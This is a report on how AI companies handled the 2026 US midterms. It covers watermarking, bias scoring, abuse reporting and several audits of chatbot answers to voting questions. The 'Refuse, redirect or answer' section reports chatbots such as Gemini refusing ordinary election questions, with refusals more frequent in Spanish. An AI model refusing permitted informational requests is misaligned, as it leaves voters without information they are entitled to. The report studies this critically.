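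On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now produces a cartoon-like illustration instead of a realistic image when someone asks for a picture that shows election interference or might discourage voting. This seems a sensible compromise, because a political cartoonist can still get a drawing of a stuffed ballot box, but someone who wants fake evidence of fraud doesn't get a realistic image. However, it relies on the software recognising the request, and someone could ask for an innocent picture of a polling station and add a false caption later.

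Google has a large threat intelligence operation. Bernard found that its most recent bulletin on influence operations at the time mentioned no campaigns that used Google's own generative AI. Outsiders can't tell from the bulletin whether there were no such campaigns, or whether Google missed them or left them out.

The companies have also begun to help secure election systems. OpenAI has offered registered makers of voting systems and state election authorities free access to models that find weaknesses in software. Google offers election websites protection against attacks that flood them with traffic, and access to a model that finds and fixes software flaws. Anthropic had given selected partners, including some in the US government, access to Mythos Preview, but by June it had announced nothing specifically for elections. Officials can judge this work for themselves, unlike the rest of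 what the companies have done. For example, a manufacturer can run one of these tools on its own code and see whether it finds real flaws.

### Transparency, and what outsiders can check

Harbath (2026), in *The Impossible Tradeoffs*, named Anthropic and the newsletter platform Substack as the companies managing their relations with the Trump administration best, because they have clear values and state them publicly. (She disclosed that she had also drafted this post with Claude.) But a company can be clear about its values and still have safeguards that don't work, so it also matters which of the companies' claims an outsider could test.

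Provenance marking is the easiest to test. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata to its images, a cryptographically signed record that can include details of where the file came from. A screenshot may remove this record, so in May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would add Google's SynthID, an invisible watermark in the image itself that is harder to lose. Google applies SynthID to the text, audio, images and video that its AI generates. Any researcher can make an image with these products, crop, compress and post it, and check whether the mark is still there.

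The marks may not help voters much. Suppose a voter receives a picture in a group chat of a polling station with its doors chained shut. She has to suspect it, save it and upload it to a checking tool. OpenAI offers a public one for images made with its own products, and Google lets people ask Gemini whether Google's AI made a file. If the tool finds a mark, she has good evidence that the picture came from AI, but she learns very little if it finds none. Another company's model may have made the picture, or somebody may have removed the mark, which OpenAI says in its own guidance is possible.

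Marks would do more good if social media platforms read them automatically and labelled the pictures, and OpenAI has offered to help platforms use them. Harbath was doubtful about labels in 2024, saying that people get tired of them and don't read them, that phone screens have little room for them, and that cookie banners had mostly just annoyed people. OpenAI also supports two federal bills on AI and elections, one of which would prohibit certain deceptive AI content about federal candidates. Bernard observes that neither bill appears to place any burden on the companies whose models make such content.

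Outsiders can also check some of the companies' claims about political bias. Anthropic scores its models on whether they engage with left-wing and right-wing prompts equally thoroughly. A model that gives one side an essay and the other a sentence scores badly. Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 percent. Anthropic has published the method and the prompts, so critics can rerun the test or write a tougher one. OpenAI has explained how it defines and measures bias, and reported that GPT-5 did better than earlier models but still had room to improve. Google's elections page doesn't discuss bias.

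Both companies' tests mark a model down for declining to discuss a political topic. Bernard doesn't see why a refusal should count as bias, and suspects that the choice reflects complaints from the American right about censorship. Refusing questions about one party more often than the other would clearly be bias, but a model that refused both equally would be even-handed, though unhelpful.

Reports on abuse are much harder to check. OpenAI has published them regularly since 2024. That year's reports came out in May, August and October, all before the US vote. After the election, OpenAI said it had seen no US election-related operation use its models to go viral or build a lasting audience. The company says it restricts or cuts off users it catches abusing its models, and in 2024 it shared what it had learned about influence operations with governments, civil society groups and other companies.

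If a report names the websites or social media accounts that an operation used, journalists and other companies can look at them. But they can't confirm that ChatGPT wrote the material, because only OpenAI has the account records. They also can't see the operations that OpenAI failed to detect.

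## How well do chatbots answer voting questions, and what should they do when asked?

Answers about voting are much easier to check than reports on abuse, because anyone can ask a chatbot a question and compare its reply with the election office's website. Several groups did this on a large scale before the 2026 midterms. Their headline failure rates ranged from zero to 90 percent, mostly because they asked different questions and defined failure differently.

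### Why voting questions are hard

American states and counties run their own elections, and legislatures and courts keep changing the rules. In Arizona, a voter whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't match the one on file used to have five business days after a federal election to confirm that the signature was hers. In 2026 she had five calendar days, so the deadline was Sunday 8 November instead of Tuesday 10 November. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that five of the six chatbots asked about this in English and Spanish gave the old deadline in at least one language. A voter who waited until Monday because of that answer would have been too late.

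Voters also leave out details the answer depends on. West Virginia's secretary of state, Kris Warner, gave an example in ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026). Someone in Harrison County might ask about voting there without naming the state, and seven other states have a Harrison County. The chatbot could then give an accurate answer for the wrong state.

Searching the web helps only if the chatbot finds a current page and picks out the relevant part. Utah asks mail voters to write four identification digits on their ballots, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. But a voter who has never heard of the rule is unlikely to ask about it directly. When the researchers asked broader questions about voting by mail, only nine of 36 answers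 mentioned the digits, and only four explained what happens without them.

### Refuse, redirect or answer

In January 2024, a group of election officials and AI researchers asked chatbots where to vote in 19121, a Philadelphia ZIP code. Google's Gemini replied, "There is no voting precinct in the United States with the code 19121," according to the Washington Examiner's *Popular chatbots generating false election information could mislead voters*. ZIP codes aren't precincts, but residents of 19121 do have polling places, and this reply would have suggested otherwise.

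Gemini could have refused to answer. A refusal can't give anyone a wrong address, but the voter has to look elsewhere, and someone who was already unsure about voting may not bother. Gemini refused many election questions in 2024 but was answering them by June 2026. Refusals also don't affect all voters equally. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that in a 2026 test of seven AI products, 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

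A redirect, which sends the user to an official or vetted source, would have worked better. Polling places depend on a street address, which the voter in 19121 hadn't given. Pennsylvania's election website can look up the polling place for an address. But a redirect adds a step, and a link is little help if the voter can't read the page. Gardner found that only 15 percent of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish.

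The most useful reply would give the voter's polling place and link to the source. To find it, the chatbot could ask for the voter's address and look it up in current official data. But a wrong answer does more damage than a refusal, because the voter has no reason to keep looking.

The right choice therefore depends on the question and on what data the chatbot has. It can reasonably state the date of a general election and link to the state's website. Without live data on polling places, it should refer voters to that website to find theirs. Chatbots already do this fairly well. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by States United, a non-profit that works with state officials, found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's election site in 88.2 percent of its replies about the nearest polling place. It did so in only 33.6 percent of its replies to other questions, though a voter who asks how to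 register needs that link just as much.

### The test in January 2024

The question about 19121 came from the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news site Proof News and researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study. They gathered the experts at Columbia University to rate answers from five models made by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the French company Mistral. The raters judged more than half of the answers inaccurate and 40 percent harmful, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. Meta's Llama 2 generated an answer that Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows. CBS News reported that four of the five models gave Nevada registration deadlines weeks before Election Day, although the state has allowed same-day registration since 2019.

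AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) expresses less concern about any single error than about the combined effect of hundreds of small ones, which could make voting seem so complicated that people give up.

OpenAI had said that month that it would direct ChatGPT users to CanIVote.org, a site run by the secretaries of state. The testers wrote in their Los Angeles Times op-ed, *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024), that OpenAI's model never did so in their tests and was inaccurate about 19 percent of the time.

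The companies objected that the group had tested the wrong product. It had sent its questions through APIs, the interfaces that developers use to build a model into their own software, and Bloomberg's *AI chatbots not ready for election prime time, study shows* (2024) acknowledged that these don't exactly reproduce what consumers see. The objection is strongest for the missing redirects, because OpenAI's promise was about ChatGPT, where it could add a link without changing the underlying model. It is weaker for the factual errors, because other businesses build chatbots through the same interfaces and could pass those errors on to voters.

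### The tests in 2026

Newer chatbots usually search the web before they answer. Six groups tested them for the midterms, and four of the groups asked mainly about how to vote. States United ran one of these four tests, and de la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) ran another. Kevin Greene of Princeton University ran the third, an audit that Bode and Groome (2026) described after the vote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*. Gardner's non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the fourth, which covered seven products.

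The other two tests covered politics more broadly. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported results published in May by Forum AI, a company that has experts evaluate chatbots. The Brennan Center tested how chatbots respond to conspiracy theories about elections. Lawrence Norden, a vice-president there, explained the results in an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026).

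| Test | What the researchers asked | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, January–February | Registration, dates, polling places, mail voting and candidates in three states; ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers | A false statement | 0% |
| Greene, in Bode and Groome | When, where and how to vote, and who is eligible | An inaccurate answer | About 5–8% for most answers |
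| Innovating for the Public Good, in Gardner, October | Voting logistics; seven products | An outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
| ISD, in de la Fuente and colleagues, June | 15 voting questions for each of ten states; six chatbots | A wrong, outdated or incomplete answer | 29% in English |
| Brennan Center, in Hendrix, August | False claims about elections; six chatbots | A factual error or a bad citation | Half |
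| Forum AI, in Bloomberg, May | Election questions in a wider test of news and politics; four chatbots | A problem with accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

The same answer could pass one test and fail another. Suppose a chatbot correctly explains how to register in Pennsylvania but leaves out the deadline and cites a page that no longer exists. States United would find no false statement, but ISD would mark the answer incomplete, and the dead link would count against it under the Brennan Center's method.

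The researchers' questions also differed in difficulty. ISD picked states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and warned that its results don't represent the whole country. It asked each question only once, although chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. Innovating for the Public Good took the wording of its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which is closer to how people type.

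States United's count of zero false statements makes the chatbots look better than it should. Midway through the study, Google changed its format, and its AI search began answering many election questions with bare lists of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, which contain no statements that could be false. ChatGPT's written answers also left out declared candidates in 88.9 percent of questions about who was running for governor. This happened most in Arizona, where at least nine people had declared and others were still filing. A voter who saw only two names might think no one else was running.

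The researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and it mentioned accuracy, publishers' concerns and making money from search. States United treated this as the company's explanation, but a chatbot's reply is poor evidence of its maker's motives.

Forum AI's 90 percent figure is easy to misread because it counts more than factual errors. Bloomberg reported that nearly 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error. The other failures involved bias or poor sources. For example, Claude cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when asked what form of government the United States has. That is a strange source, but the answer may well have been right. Harbath wrote under her headline in Anchor Change that the tools are "wrong 90% of the time", though she explains in the text what the figure includes. She also discloses that she is one of Forum AI's experts.

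### Differences between products and languages

Comparisons within a single test are more reliable, because every product was asked the same questions. In ISD's test, 89 percent of the English answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were accurate and complete, as were 84 percent of those from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 64 percent, about the same as for the models from xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. Meta's chatbot twice gave Election Day as 4 November, a day late. In the October test for Innovating for the Public Good, one in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of those from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. Gardner says 5.9 percent of the voting answers in that sample could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

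The companies' objection from 2024 also applies to some of these scores, because ISD used developer interfaces for every company except Meta. ISD acknowledged that consumer products may have extra safeguards.

One of those safeguards in Claude is a banner that appears alongside answers to election questions and directs users to TurboVote, a voter information service. States United recommends that other companies copy the banner because it works even when the model's answer is poor. A test through the developer interface would miss it. But the banner doesn't correct a wrong date in the answer next to it, and a voter who thinks she already has the date may not click.

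Every model ISD tested gave worse answers in Spanish than in English. Overall, 71 percent of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55 percent of Spanish ones. Most of the gap came from missing details, such as a deadline or the option of casting a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they confirm the voter is eligible. When the researchers asked in Spanish whether they could vote by mail, only 42 percent of answers were complete. Greene also found lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

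Chatbots were much better at rebutting false claims. The Brennan Center's researchers posed as people who sympathised with conspiracy theories, and every chatbot disputed every theory, even after repeated pushing. This surprised Norden, who had expected them to end up agreeing with the user. The six chatbots ISD tested refuted 91 percent of misleading claims in English. They did worse on claims journalists had covered less. Five of the six failed to refute one about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

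Chatbots were also bad at recognising fakes. Norden said they often described AI-generated images as real, including images they had made themselves, and sometimes invented a photographer or an event to match. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a fake picture of dumped ballots is real may therefore become more convinced by it.

### How many voters ask

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 people in mid-October and found that only 8 percent of American adults were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections (Van Green 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). That is still roughly 20 million people, most of whom wanted to know about candidates or issues rather than how to vote.

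Harbath's May poll with the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, found that a similar share, 9 percent, had used AI for political purposes. The poll sampled 1,010 likely voters, according to Anchor Change's *AI, Voters, and the 2026 Midterms* (2026). Figures are higher when polls include people's intentions. Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that about one in five of the Rainey Center's respondents had used AI this way or might do so. In another May poll, 15 percent of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026).

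These figures all miss some of the people who read AI-written answers. States United cites a Pew finding that 60 percent of adults read the AI summaries above their search results, and Harbath thinks most voters who see such text will just feel that they Googled something.

Harbath worries most about why people turn to AI. Of those who had used it for politics or might, 43 percent wanted it to check facts. She also found that 59 percent of existing users trusted the answers, far more than non-users did, and concluded that the people most exposed to errors are also the most confident. She may be right, but the poll doesn't show that using AI makes anyone overconfident, because people who already trust it are more likely to use it. The 59 percent figure also has a margin of error of around ten points, since existing users made up only nine percent of the 1,010 respondents, or about 90 people.

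Harbath wrote in May that the companies take the problem seriously and that it is hard to solve. In June she remarked that platforms' enforcement lags behind their policies, but she named no companies and gave no examples.

### Better sources

Companies can reduce errors by giving the chatbot current data instead of leaving it to search the web. Democracy Works, the non-profit that runs TurboVote, offers a live feed of election information. Its chief executive, Luis Lozada, says in States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026) that the feed takes each piece of data from the jurisdiction responsible for it. If a county moves a polling place, a chatbot using the feed doesn't have to find the right page and work out whether it is current.

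OpenAI announced in May that ChatGPT would use this data from the autumn for registration, deadlines and voting locations. It also arranged for the Associated Press to supply live vote counts on election night in the United States and Brazil. Live counts address a different problem, since a model can't learn results in training before the votes are counted. Anthropic instead sends people to Democracy Works' TurboVote.

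Harbath, who approves of both arrangements, sits on Democracy Works's board, and Lozada runs it, so they each have an interest in this solution. It hasn't been tested well yet. ISD collected its answers in June, before ChatGPT was due to receive its new data. In October, one in ten of ChatGPT's voting answers was still wrong or outdated, but Gardner doesn't say how many of those answers drew on the feed.

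Data about polling places won't give chatbots a complete list of candidates, so States United wants AI companies to connect their products to states' candidate filings. Companies tend to arrange partnerships for election data around big national elections, which leaves out local votes and much of the world. The British think tank Demos found misinformation in answers to 34 percent of its questions about three constituencies in the 2026 Scottish election, including wrong dates and a false claim that voters needed identification. Harbath guesses that Scotland wasn't a high enough priority for the companies.

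Official sources can also disappear, like the federal pages behind many of the dead links in the Brennan Center's test. Norden worried more that a formerly trusted agency might publish false information and chatbots would keep citing it. He said he didn't know what companies should do in that case. State and local offices run the elections, so relying on them avoids part of this problem, but their websites can contain old PDFs and pages from past elections.

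ISD advises election officials to clean up those pages, regularly ask chatbots the questions voters ask, and report the mistakes. This would be inexpensive, and a clerk would often notice a wrong deadline before an engineer did. But someone at the company has to receive the report and act on it before the deadline passes. At a Georgetown University meeting just before the midterms, policy analyst Isabel Linzer said there was still a sizable gap in communication between AI companies and election officials.
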